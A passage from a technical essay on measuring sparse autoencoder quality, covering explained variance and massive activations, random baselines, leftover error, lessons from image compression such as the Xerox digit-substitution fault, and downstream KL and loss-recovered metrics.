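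Variance is also a poor guide to how much a part of an activation affects the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who looked for the directions in a model's activations that most affect which words it produces, now or later. They approximated the vector for a concept using 16 of these directions at a time, which captured only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they swapped this part for the matching part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. An SAE could lose the influential part of such a vector and raise FVU by only 0.07. Nobody has tested whether SAEs do lose it, and the experiment used a proprietary model that outsiders can't examine.

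Squared error can also give a large weight to a direction that has little effect on the output. At one site in another model, Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained on squared error had devoted 593 features to that direction.

### Massive activations

The enormous numbers behind a dominant activation direction are known as massive activations. They occur at a few token positions, often including the first. Early layers write them, and later layers use those tokens as a place to direct attention when no other token is relevant. Delisle and Tan split the FVU into the error along the dominant direction and the error in everything else, which they call content:

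FVU_total = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_content

Here w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total FVU is about (1 − w) times the content FVU. In DINOv2-base, a vision model, w was 0.962 and the content FVU was 0.343. Multiplying 0.343 by 1 − w, or 0.038, gives a total FVU of 0.013, which is the figure a paper would normally report.

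| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.255 |
| DINOv2-base | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 |

Qwen's SAEs rank first of the five on total FVU but fourth on content FVU, while Gemma's move from last to second. The ranking on total FVU follows the size of the dominant direction and depends little on the SAEs.

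An experiment on DINOv2 shows the same thing with the model's weights held fixed. Delisle and Tan added a "register", an extra token that doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and redirected the output of 50 neurons to it, which removed the huge values from the image tokens. The dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 96% to 4%. Total FVU rose from 0.013 to 0.415, which looks like a thirtyfold deterioration, but content FVU rose only from 0.343 to 0.429.

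Cosine similarity has the same weakness. If the activation is (100, 3, 4) and the reconstruction is (100, 0, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.999 even though the reconstruction keeps only the first number. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) measured SAEs on twelve vision models. In nine of them, the average cosine similarity was 0.998 or 0.999 on tokens with outlying activations, but only 0.87–0.95 over all tokens.

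Leaving out the first token of each text is a common remedy, but it doesn't always work. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3–4% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share was still 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it was 99.7%.

Another remedy is to leave out tokens whose activations have unusually large norms. Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, was trained this way. Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs, from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and got a total FVU of 0.149 and a content FVU of 15.7. An SAE trained without massive activations can make errors on them that are much larger than the ordinary variation in the content. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, content FVU fell to 0.283, but total FVU rose to 0.277 because the exclusion removed most of the variance in the denominator.

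The distortion can persist even on ordinary tokens. For the paper's own Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, total FVU on tokens below a length cutoff was 0.014, while content FVU was 0.278. A likely reason is that the massive activations had pulled the average μ so far from the ordinary activations that they all seemed to deviate from it by a large amount. Anyone who filters tokens should therefore recompute the average afterwards.

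The choice between the two errors can also determine which SAE looks better. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that they vary about equally in every direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut content FVU by 39% but made total FVU 2.4 times as high. The whitened SAE disturbed the model's predictions less, so in this case content FVU ranked the two SAEs correctly.

### High scores without the right features

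A low content FVU doesn't show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. In the synthetic test described earlier, most SAE designs missed over 90% of the true features despite respectable scores. The features in that test share only 100 dimensions, so their directions overlap heavily, and a combination of wrong vectors can approximate the sum of the right ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a similar finding from another synthetic benchmark, where some encoders used the overlap between true features to improve their reconstructions without recovering those features.

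To test how much of an SAE's score depends on learned features, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, they froze the dictionary vectors at random values. In another, training could adjust the vectors, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they froze the encoder instead. They report an explained variance of 0.79 for these baselines and 0.85 for fully trained SAEs.

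An SAE with 73,728 dictionary vectors, about 160 of them active at a time, can approximate activations fairly well with almost any set of vectors. A researcher who reports 85% should therefore compare it with the baseline's 79%, not with zero. The baselines are not entirely random, though. Their unfrozen parts still learned from the data, and a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in other directions set by training.

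In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then trained SAEs with 32 active features on the activations. In many settings, explained variance and cosine similarity were close to those for the trained models, although the random models had learned nothing.

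The input text probably accounts for much of this. A word has the same embedding each time it appears, and random layers preserve much of that regularity. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random vectors in place of word embeddings, the SAEs often did far worse. In random models, SAEs found features that responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models the features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Neither explained variance nor cosine similarity reflected this difference.

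A test with known answers can distinguish SAEs trained on a trained model from SAEs trained on a random one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes SAEs trained on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. Researchers scored how well the features identified properties of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a random one. When the task was to rebuild the board from highly precise features, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

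Simpler methods provide another baseline. Heimersheim's clusters explained 86–87% of the variance at layer 3 of Pythia-70M while using one cluster per token. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction holds 82% of the variance at that layer. If the same is true of Heimersheim's data, which came from a different source, the clusters explained only 20–30% of the variance outside that direction (the content variance). Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 89% of the content variance with 64 active features. Delisle and Tan also compared SAEs with principal components, choosing the best 64 components separately for each token. In GPT-2, the components left 36% of the content variance unexplained, against 14% for the SAE. SAEs therefore compress activations much better than these alternatives, but doubt remains about what their features mean.

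Explained variance is weak evidence that an SAE's features are real, which matters more for some conclusions than for others. An SAE with random dictionary vectors can still preserve the information that a prompt is a test, and a refitted readout could then find it in the reconstructions. But if an analyst reads the list of active features and concludes that the model is representing the concept of a test, that conclusion depends on the features being real.

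### What the leftover error contains

The error x − x̂ is a vector with its own structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them to predict the error from the activation, and tested the predictions on the rest. If the error were random noise, the activation would not help to predict it.

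A regression predicting the error vector from the activation had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the error's squared length gave 0.70 to 0.95. The first result suggests that SAEs consistently fail on whole groups of directions. SAE reconstructions are also about 10% too short, but the predicted error pointed in a different direction from the activation, so shortness alone can't explain why the error vector is predictable.

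According to the paper's summary, about half of the error vector is predictable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this figure is an average of R² over the activation's dimensions, not a share of the total error. Suppose one dimension has an error variance of 9 and an R² of 0.2, and another has an error variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 26% of the total variance (2.6 out of 10).

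Engels and colleagues next asked what happens as SAEs grow. In middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, a larger dictionary reduced the predictable part of the error and left the rest roughly constant. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of dictionary entries. The curve gives an FVU of 0.31 for 16,384 entries and 0.22 for about a million, so a dictionary 64 times as large removes only 30% of the error. It never falls below 0.186, however large M becomes. That floor is an extrapolation for SAEs of this kind, and other methods might get below it.

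Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If a safety conclusion depends on those tokens, using a larger SAE may not help much.

The unpredictable part of the error seems harder for SAEs to represent. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, FVU was 0.59 for the unpredictable part and 0.54 for the predictable part, though this difference is modest and comes from a single pair of SAEs. A better method of choosing which features to activate lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but barely reduced the unpredictable part. Leaving out the unpredictable part raised the model's prediction loss about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

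After these 2024 results, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. Their error was smaller than that of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. This supports the idea that the predictable part consists largely of ordinary features that a general SAE has no room for. An analyst with a narrow question could therefore benefit from an SAE trained on the relevant kind of text, but the unpredictable part of the error would remain.

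Massive activations don't fully account for the leftover error. Engels and colleagues had already excluded the first 200 tokens of each text. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, their SAEs still left 11–28% of the content variance unexplained across nine language models.

### What to report

A single figure for explained variance is hard to interpret without the following details:

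- State the formula, and say which tokens went into the average μ. Dividing totals should be the default.
- Say whether the SAE normalises activations before encoding them, and give the error in the original units too. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times after normalisation.
- Give total and content FVU side by side, with the dominant direction's share of the variance. If some tokens were left out, give the cutoff and the share removed, and say what happens to those tokens when someone uses the SAE.
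- Include a baseline with the same number of active features, such as an SAE with a frozen random dictionary. A claim that the features reflect something the model *learned* also needs an SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model.
- Measure the error on the inputs that the safety conclusion is about, as well as on general text.

Comparing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on a narrow set of prompts with FVU on general text can mislead, because the denominators differ. Activations on a narrow set, such as requests for help with weapons, vary less around their mean than activations on general text, so FVU can be higher even if the squared error is the same. Reporting the MSE on both sets, or dividing both MSEs by the variance on general text, avoids this.

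If the analyst has labelled examples, it is better still to measure the error along the direction of interest. For a unit vector u, such as the normalised difference between the average activations on tests and on ordinary prompts, this is

FVU_u = Σ (u · (x_n − x̂_n))² / Σ (u · (x_n − μ))²

In the earlier example with three components and 3 bits, the overall FVU was 0.11, but FVU along the third component was 1. Measuring FVU along a single direction takes just as little compute, but it loses one advantage of activation error because someone has to know which direction to check.

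## What image compression learned about error and realism

Squared error was also the standard measure in image compression, and engineers came to distrust it because pictures that scored well often looked blurred. Some designed distortion measures closer to human judgement. Others kept the distortion measure and added a separate requirement of realism, meaning that the reconstructions as a group should look like real pictures.

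### Why squared error rewards blur

Suppose a compressed file doesn't determine whether a pixel at the edge of an object was black (0) or white (1), and the two are equally likely. If the decoder outputs either colour, it is wrong half the time and the average squared error is 0.5. If it outputs mid-grey, the squared error is always 0.25. A decoder that minimises squared error therefore outputs grey, even though the original has no grey there, and across a whole picture this blurs sharp edges.

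In general, the reconstruction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the originals that fit the compressed data, weighted by their probability. Averaging valid pictures often produces an invalid one. Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* by adding noise to handwritten digits and computing the reconstruction with the lowest squared error. The results were grey and blurred, although the originals contained only black and white.

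Compression also removes fine detail outright. Texture makes up little of a picture's variance, so reverse water-filling gives it no bits, just as it gave none to the third component in the earlier example. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) gives this as the reason JPEG pictures look blurry at low bit rates.

Reconstructions can misrepresent the originals even when none of them is an average. Blau and Michaeli consider a signal that can only be −1, 0 or 1 and reaches the decoder with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added. Suppose the three values have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the distortion is the share of wrong guesses. The best strategy is to guess 1 whenever the received number is positive and −1 otherwise. Every guess is a valid value, but the reconstructions never include 0, which makes up a fifth of the originals. An analyst who scores reconstructions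 by how often they give the right label could lose an uncommon label in the same way.

### Better distortion measures

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues published in 2004, compares small windows of two pictures:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_x̂ + c₁)(2σ_xx̂ + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_x̂² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_x̂² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_xx̂ is the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical windows. The factors containing μ compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and pattern. Blur reduces contrast, so it lowers the score even when pixel errors are small.

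LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures by running both through a network trained to recognise images and adding up the weighted squared differences between their activations. Two photographs of grass can differ in almost every pixel and still produce similar activations. The closest counterpart in interpretability is downstream KL, which also judges a reconstruction by its effect on a network.

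Measures of this kind have a cost that is easy to overlook. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, start from the fact that the recognition network φ can stretch the difference between two pictures only by some limited factor L:

‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖² ≤ L² ‖x − x̂‖²

Pictures that are close in pixels must therefore be close in features, but many pixels can differ without changing the features much. So keeping the feature error (divided by L²) within a given limit never requires a higher rate than keeping the pixel error within that limit. Strano and colleagues then trained variational autoencoders, which compress each image into an internal code and are penalized for the information stored there. As they shifted weight from pixel error to LPIPS or another neural loss, the code stored less information in every configuration they tested. They warn that the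 reconstructions may not show that information has been lost.

A perceptual measure is meant to ignore differences people don't care about, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. But the recognition network used to compute it determines which differences are ignored, just as a model's later layers do when an analyst relies on downstream KL.

Better measures also didn't eliminate unnatural pictures. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge pictures to four times their size. They scored each one by six distortion measures, including SSIM and a distance between neural network features, and by an automatic rating of how natural its pictures looked. Among the leading algorithms, those with lower distortion produced less natural pictures, whichever of the six measures was used. People had rated the pictures from one algorithm, SRGAN, very highly, but none of the distortion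 measures reflected this.

### Realism as a separate requirement

Blau and Michaeli define realism without reference to the particular original. A judge sees one picture, which is equally likely to be an original or a reconstruction, and must say which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability

½ + ½ TV(p_X, p_X̂)

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of originals, p_X, and the distribution of reconstructions, p_X̂. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Under perfect realism, the judge can do no better than chance. But realism alone is not enough, because a decoder that ignores the compressed file and outputs a random real photograph is also perfectly realistic.

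The perception-distortion function gives the best realism available at each level of distortion:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here Δ is any distortion measure and d is any divergence between distributions, such as TV. The minimum is over all ways of producing a reconstruction from the degraded data. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D increases and that, for most common divergences, it is convex, so close to the lowest achievable distortion, a small further reduction in distortion can greatly reduce realism. They also prove that minimising distortion alone cannot guarantee realism, whichever measure is used. If the data are incomplete and the best reconstruction is unique, then even when minimising a measure produces the right distribution for one source, an arbitrarily small change in the source can make the distributions differ.

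Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added the rate. Their rate-distortion-perception function is Shannon's function with one more constraint:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Tightening the realism limit P raises the rate needed for a given distortion, or the distortion at a given rate. For squared error there is a ceiling on the price. Let Y be the compressed file and m the average of the originals that fit it. Instead of outputting m, the decoder can pick one of those originals at random, according to their probabilities. Over many files, its outputs then have exactly the same distribution as the originals. The error is

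E‖X − X̂‖² = E‖X − m‖² + E‖X̂ − m‖² = 2 E‖X − m‖²

The first equality holds because, given the file, the original and the random pick are independent and both have average m. The second holds because they have the same distribution. Perfect realism is therefore possible with at most twice the minimum squared error. For the uncertain pixel, a random choice between black and white has an error of 0.5, exactly twice the error of grey.

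Doubling the error can be the difference between a vague picture and a false one. Blau and Michaeli trained 98 pairs of encoders and decoders on handwritten digits, varying the bit rate and the weight on realism. At 2 bits per image, the encoder can send only four different messages, too few to distinguish ten digits. The decoder trained on squared error alone produced four blurred shapes. The decoders trained for realism produced sharp, varied digits, but most were not the digit in the original. Adding a distance between neural network features to the squared error weakened the tradeoff between error and realism but did not remove it.

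### A Gaussian source at one bit

Requiring realism can increase the squared error by much less than a factor of two. For independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and a rate of 1 bit per number, the formula from the first section gives a lowest possible squared error of 2⁻² = 0.25. The reconstruction that achieves this error has a variance of only 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because averaging pulls every number towards the mean, just as it blurs an image.

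Multiplying the reconstruction by 1/√0.75, or about 1.155, restores the variance to 1. Its covariance with the original becomes 1.155 × 0.75 = 0.866, so the squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.866 = 0.268. Each reconstructed number now has the right distribution, and the error has risen by only 7%. The general formula, which follows from a theorem in *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression* (2021), is

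D(R, P) = σ² 2^(−2R) + [max(0, σ(1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R))) − √P)]²

P is the largest squared Wasserstein-2 distance allowed between the two distributions. This squared distance is the smallest average squared change that would turn one into the other. With σ = 1, R = 1 and P = 0, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.018 = 0.268.

A decoder can also restore the variance by adding random noise of variance 0.25, which amounts to picking at random among the originals that fit the code. The table compares the three reconstructions. The SSIM column assumes a long window with equal average brightness and ignores the small constants in the formula.

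| Reconstruction | Variance | Squared error | SSIM | Information about the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest squared error | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.857 | 1 bit |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.268 | 0.866 | 1 bit |
| Noise added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 bits |

The unscaled reconstruction ranks first on squared error and the rescaled one ranks first on SSIM. The two are equally good for an analyst who refits the readout, because the scaling can be undone. Adding noise, however, permanently destroys information. A reconstruction can therefore become "more realistic" through a harmless change of scale or through a change that loses information.

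### What counts as realistic

Noise is useful if realism applies to whole sequences of numbers. At 1 bit per number, a code has at most 2ⁿ different messages for a block of n numbers, so a decoder without randomness can produce at most 2ⁿ different blocks. These can't match the continuous distribution of the originals. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) explains that if the decoder has a source of random numbers and the encoder doesn't, exactly matching the distribution of whole sequences doubles the minimum squared error, to 0.5 in the Gaussian example.

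The error falls if the encoder and decoder share random bits in advance, because the encoder can take them into account. The formulas in Chen and Khisti give an error of 0.32 with one shared random bit per number and 0.268 with unlimited shared bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory for the Quadratic Wasserstein Space* (2025) solved the problem for squared error and Wasserstein-2 distance with any limited amount of shared randomness. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness* (2026) covers signals with several components, where the designer must divide both bits and shared randomness among the components.

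Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, reject defining realism as a match between distributions. Under that definition, realism is a property of a whole collection, so asking whether one picture is realistic is meaningless, yet people judge pictures one at a time. Nobody could tell by eye whether pictures came from nature or from a very large but fixed set, even though the two distributions differ. The theory also implies that a codec needs far more shared random bits than compressed bits, but no practical codec has shown this need.

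We can avoid the need for shared randomness by requiring only that each number on its own has the right distribution, but this requirement is too weak. A decoder for fair coin flips could output 010101… half the time and 101010… the other half. Every position would then have the right distribution, although both sequences are obviously artificial.

Hamdi and colleagues propose that a reconstruction should instead satisfy a critic, a function δ that gives a high score to signals that look wrong. A critic must obey

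Σ p(x) 2^δ(x) ≤ 1

where p is the distribution of real signals. This limits false alarms, since a real signal can score 10 or more with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. One critic might look at the longest run of heads in a series of coin flips, which should be about 10 in 1,000 flips. People who invent a "random" series usually make the runs too short. Realism then means that, for every critic a computer could run, the average score stays bounded as the signals get longer.

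This requirement is easier to meet than matching distributions, although it sounds stricter. Hamdi and colleagues prove that codes without any randomness can meet it at the same rate and distortion that the older theory reached only with shared randomness. Their proof covers only sources with finitely many values, but if the same were true of the Gaussian source, the error would be 0.268 instead of 0.5. The critic can also be applied to a batch of reconstructions together. Shared randomness becomes necessary only if the batch grows exponentially with the length of the signal, at which point the critic in effect has access to the whole distribution.

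The result explains why engineers managed without the shared randomness, but it doesn't give them a score they can compute, because the proof combines all computable critics into one that no computer can run. In practice, engineers still rely on human ratings or on networks trained to tell real pictures from reconstructions. Hamdi and Gündüz also describe a compromise called Wasserstein distortion, which compares the distributions of local features in the original and the reconstruction. Engineers have already used it to train a leading codec.

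### Sharp but false

Neither definition of realism requires a reconstruction to be true to its original. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and found that the copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, explains that text recognition was switched off, so the machine was altering the picture itself.

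To save space, the software cut each page into small patches, grouped patches that looked alike, and stored one patch per group. It then printed the stored patch wherever a member of the group had been. If it grouped a 6 with a stored 8, it printed a sharp 8 in place of the 6. The squared error was small because a 6 and an 8 differ in few pixels, and the 8 was realistic because it was a real 8 from elsewhere on the page. A lossless version of this method also stores the difference between each patch and its replacement, but Xerox's software apparently left out this step.

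Xerox (2013) told customers that substitution was unlikely with normal office documents at the factory settings, and promised a patch. Kriesel had already reproduced the fault at those settings. By his account, the fault affected hundreds of thousands of machines and went unnoticed for eight years. In 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned the image format involved, JBIG2, for archiving, although the format itself had not caused the fault.

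Codecs built on generative models can make the same kind of error without copying anything. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, inspected 552 test images after compression with neural codecs. In one image, the HiFiC codec changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits were clear enough for both people and Google's text recognition to read. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so readers could at least tell not to rely on them.

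In other images, brake lights went out, people disappeared from a park, and green arrows on traffic lights became round lights, which would permit drivers to go in any direction. The changes were usually in small details. Hofer and Böhme call such a change a miscompression if a person would describe the relevant part of the picture differently in the original and the reconstruction, which means the description doesn't survive in the sense used here.

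*Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (Yang and Mandt, 2026) reports that codecs at extremely low bit rates can invent large structures in a scene, and that squared error, multi-scale SSIM and LPIPS all become unreliable measures of quality in this range. Researchers have begun to check specific content instead, such as whether software still finds the same objects in the same places. This is close to naming a conclusion in advance and then testing whether the reconstruction still supports it.

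### Shrinkage and blur in SAEs

The closest counterpart of blur in SAEs is shrinkage. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions were roughly 10% shorter than the original vectors. Shrinkage can have two causes, which need different remedies.

One cause of shrunken feature scores is a training penalty proportional to the scores, which some SAEs add to squared error. For a single feature with true score a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the SAE's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a is larger than λ/2, the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true score of 3 becomes 2.5. The penalty is meant to keep most scores at zero, and the shrinkage is a side effect. TopK SAEs avoid it by limiting the number of active features directly.

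The other cause is squared error itself. If no overall rescaling can reduce the error, the variance of the reconstructions equals (1 − FVU) times the variance of the originals, just as it was 0.75 in the Gaussian example. At an FVU of 0.2, the reconstructions' deviations from the average activation are √0.8, or 0.89, times their proper size. They are 11% too short even without any penalty, which is close to what Engels and colleagues observed. Much of the shrinkage in such SAEs may therefore be blur caused by minimizing squared error.

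An analyst can separate the two causes by multiplying the reconstructions' deviations from their average by a constant and finding the constant that gives the lowest squared error on fresh data. If it is above 1, the SAE shrinks its reconstructions more than squared error requires, and correcting this improves both error and realism. Once the best constant is 1, stretching the reconstructions further improves realism but increases error. For an SAE with an FVU of 0.2, restoring the full variance would raise FVU to 0.211. Stretching recovers no lost information, so a feature missing from the reconstruction stays missing.

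### Two viewers with different needs

In image compression, a person views the reconstruction. When a researcher splices a reconstruction into a model, it goes to the later layers, which were trained only on real activations. If the reconstruction averages two very different activations that fit the same description, it may resemble neither, and the later layers may respond in a way they never would to a real activation. Researchers who run an isolated circuit often fill in the missing components with values from another prompt, partly to avoid such unnatural inputs.

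The parallel with eyesight is imperfect. Many language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer processes it, which cancels most of a uniform shrinkage. But the layer then adds its output to the activation at its original scale. If the spliced activation is 11% too short, new contributions are about 12% too large relative to it. Simple shrinkage can therefore still affect the output, though differently from the way a dim or blurred picture affects a viewer. The later layers also process one text at a time, so they are closer to a test of single outputs than to a comparison of whole distributions. Researchers have to measure how strongly a given model reacts by splicing.

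A safety analyst is a second viewer, and realism can leave the analyst worse off. In the earlier three-component example, minimising squared error replaced the third component with a constant zero, losing the sign that showed whether the model classified its input as a test. Chen and Khisti note that an active realism constraint gives every component of a Gaussian signal some rate, however small its variance. Whether this recovers the lost sign depends on how much rate the third component gets.

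| | Lowest squared error | Each component has its full variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the three components | 2, 1, 0 | 1.95, 1.02, 0.03 |
| FVU | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| Variance of the third component after reconstruction | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sign of the third component correct | no sign to read | 57% of the time |

With perfect realism and the lowest squared error that it allows, the third component receives only 0.03 bits, so the decoder must supply nearly all of its variation. An analyst who reads the sign would report a test on half of all prompts and be wrong 43% of the time, and nothing about the reconstruction would look suspicious. The constant zero was also uninformative, but an analyst could see that it was. Weighting the error in the third component by 16, as in the first section, gave the right sign 78% of the time with the same 3 bits. For a known safety signal, a distortion measure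 that gives it more weight uses the bits better than realism does. Text descriptions carry a similar risk, since a language model can write a fluent, specific but false sentence about an activation.

The two viewers don't have to share a reconstruction. Yang and Mandt describe a two-stage codec. The first stage produces the picture with the lowest squared error, which can serve as a quick preview, and the second adds realistic detail. For squared error and Wasserstein-2 distance, one encoder is optimal for both stages when the encoder and decoder share no randomness. An analyst could likewise draw conclusions from the plain reconstruction and splice the realistic one into the model. The second stage works only from the output of the first, so it can't add information about the original activation. If even a refitted readout detects no sign of a test in the plain reconstruction, any sign of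 one in the realistic version came from the decoder.

Another check is to run a random decoder several times. Details that change between runs are not in the compressed description, though details that stay the same may still be false. One of Kriesel's two Xerox machines produced different wrong numbers on each scan of the construction plan, but the other produced the same wrong numbers every time.

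## Measuring the change in the model's output distribution

Squared error weights every direction of an activation equally, although a model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Downstream KL instead measures how much a reconstruction changes the model's predictions, so it takes more compute, and it doesn't detect reconstruction errors that the later layers don't respond to.

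### The procedure

1. Run the original model on a text and record its probabilities for the next token at each position t. Call this distribution P_t.
2. Run the model again with the reconstructions spliced in at the chosen layer. Call the new distribution Q_t.
3. At each position, sum over all tokens y in the vocabulary:

   KL_t = Σ_y P_t(y) ln(P_t(y) / Q_t(y))

4. Report the mean over positions, along with high percentiles and the worst cases.

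KL computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. If the original model is certain of one token, the KL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the spliced model gives that token. A KL of 0.02 then means the spliced model gives the token a probability of 98%, a KL of 0.7 means 50%, and a KL of 3 means 5%.

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the original model gives a one-in-a-million chance to a token that would begin a harmful answer, and the spliced model gives it 5%. The KL from original to spliced is only 0.05, because the formula weights each token by its original probability. If the two probabilities are swapped, the same KL is 0.49. Downstream KL is therefore much more sensitive to behaviour that the reconstruction has lost than to behaviour that it has added.

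Analysts must also decide how many positions to splice. Activations at later positions depend on those at earlier ones, so errors can build up if every activation in the text is replaced with a reconstruction. Splicing at one position isolates a single error, so the analyst can follow its effect on later tokens.

### Cross-entropy loss

Many SAE papers report the change in cross-entropy loss instead of KL. The loss at one position is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Delisle and Tan use the term "splice cost" for the increase in average loss after splicing.

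The loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token. Suppose a text continues with "The". The original model gives "The" 50%, "Sorry" 40% and "Sure" 10%, while the spliced model gives "The" 50%, "Sorry" 10% and "Sure" 40%. The loss is the same for both, but the KL is 0.42 nats, and an analyst studying refusals would care about the difference.

Many changes among the other tokens may be noise that no explanation of the model needs to reproduce, but KL already gives little weight to most changes to tokens that the original model gave very low probability. A measure that only rewards correct predictions is a poor fit for a safety conclusion, because the original model's mistakes may be what the analyst wants to explain.

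If the model's probabilities exactly matched the true frequencies of the next token, the expected increase in loss would equal the expected KL. Real models don't match them exactly, and splicing can even lower the loss. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on activations from several layers of a small Llama model. For each token, the method picks the layer that matters most to the prediction and splices in a reconstruction there. With 64 active features, this lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction, but their method uses the actual next token to choose the layer, which may leak some information about that token. A spliced model that predicts better than the original still behaves differently from it, and KL, which can't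 be negative, counts that difference as distortion.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters

A loss increase of 0.1 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often convert it to a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_ablated is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this measure on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. A reconstruction scores 1 if it matches the original model's loss and 0 if it does no better than zeros.

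Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 for the spliced model and 13 for the ablated model. The loss recovered is 10/11, or 91%. But the rise in loss from 2 to 3 cuts the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 5%, a large drop in capability. The score is high because the ablated model is so bad. Its loss is higher than the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. If the ablated model's loss were 6 instead, the same reconstruction would score 75%.

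Switching from loss to KL doesn't remove the problem if the score is still normalized by zero ablation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a KL score that divides the improvement over zero ablation by the KL of zero ablation. With a KL of 1 for the spliced reconstruction and 11 for zero ablation, this score would again be 91%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a different scale, based on how much training compute a model would need to match the loss measured with the SAE spliced in. For a 16-million-feature SAE they trained on GPT-4, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered scale.

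The two figures are compatible. Suppose, using made-up values rather than GPT-4's real ones, that the original loss is 2, the ablated loss is 13, and training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by 0.2. A spliced model with a loss of 2.2 then recovers 1 − 0.2/11, or 98.2%, of the loss. Models of very different ability can differ only slightly in loss, and dividing that difference by 11, the gap between the ablated and original losses, makes it look negligible.

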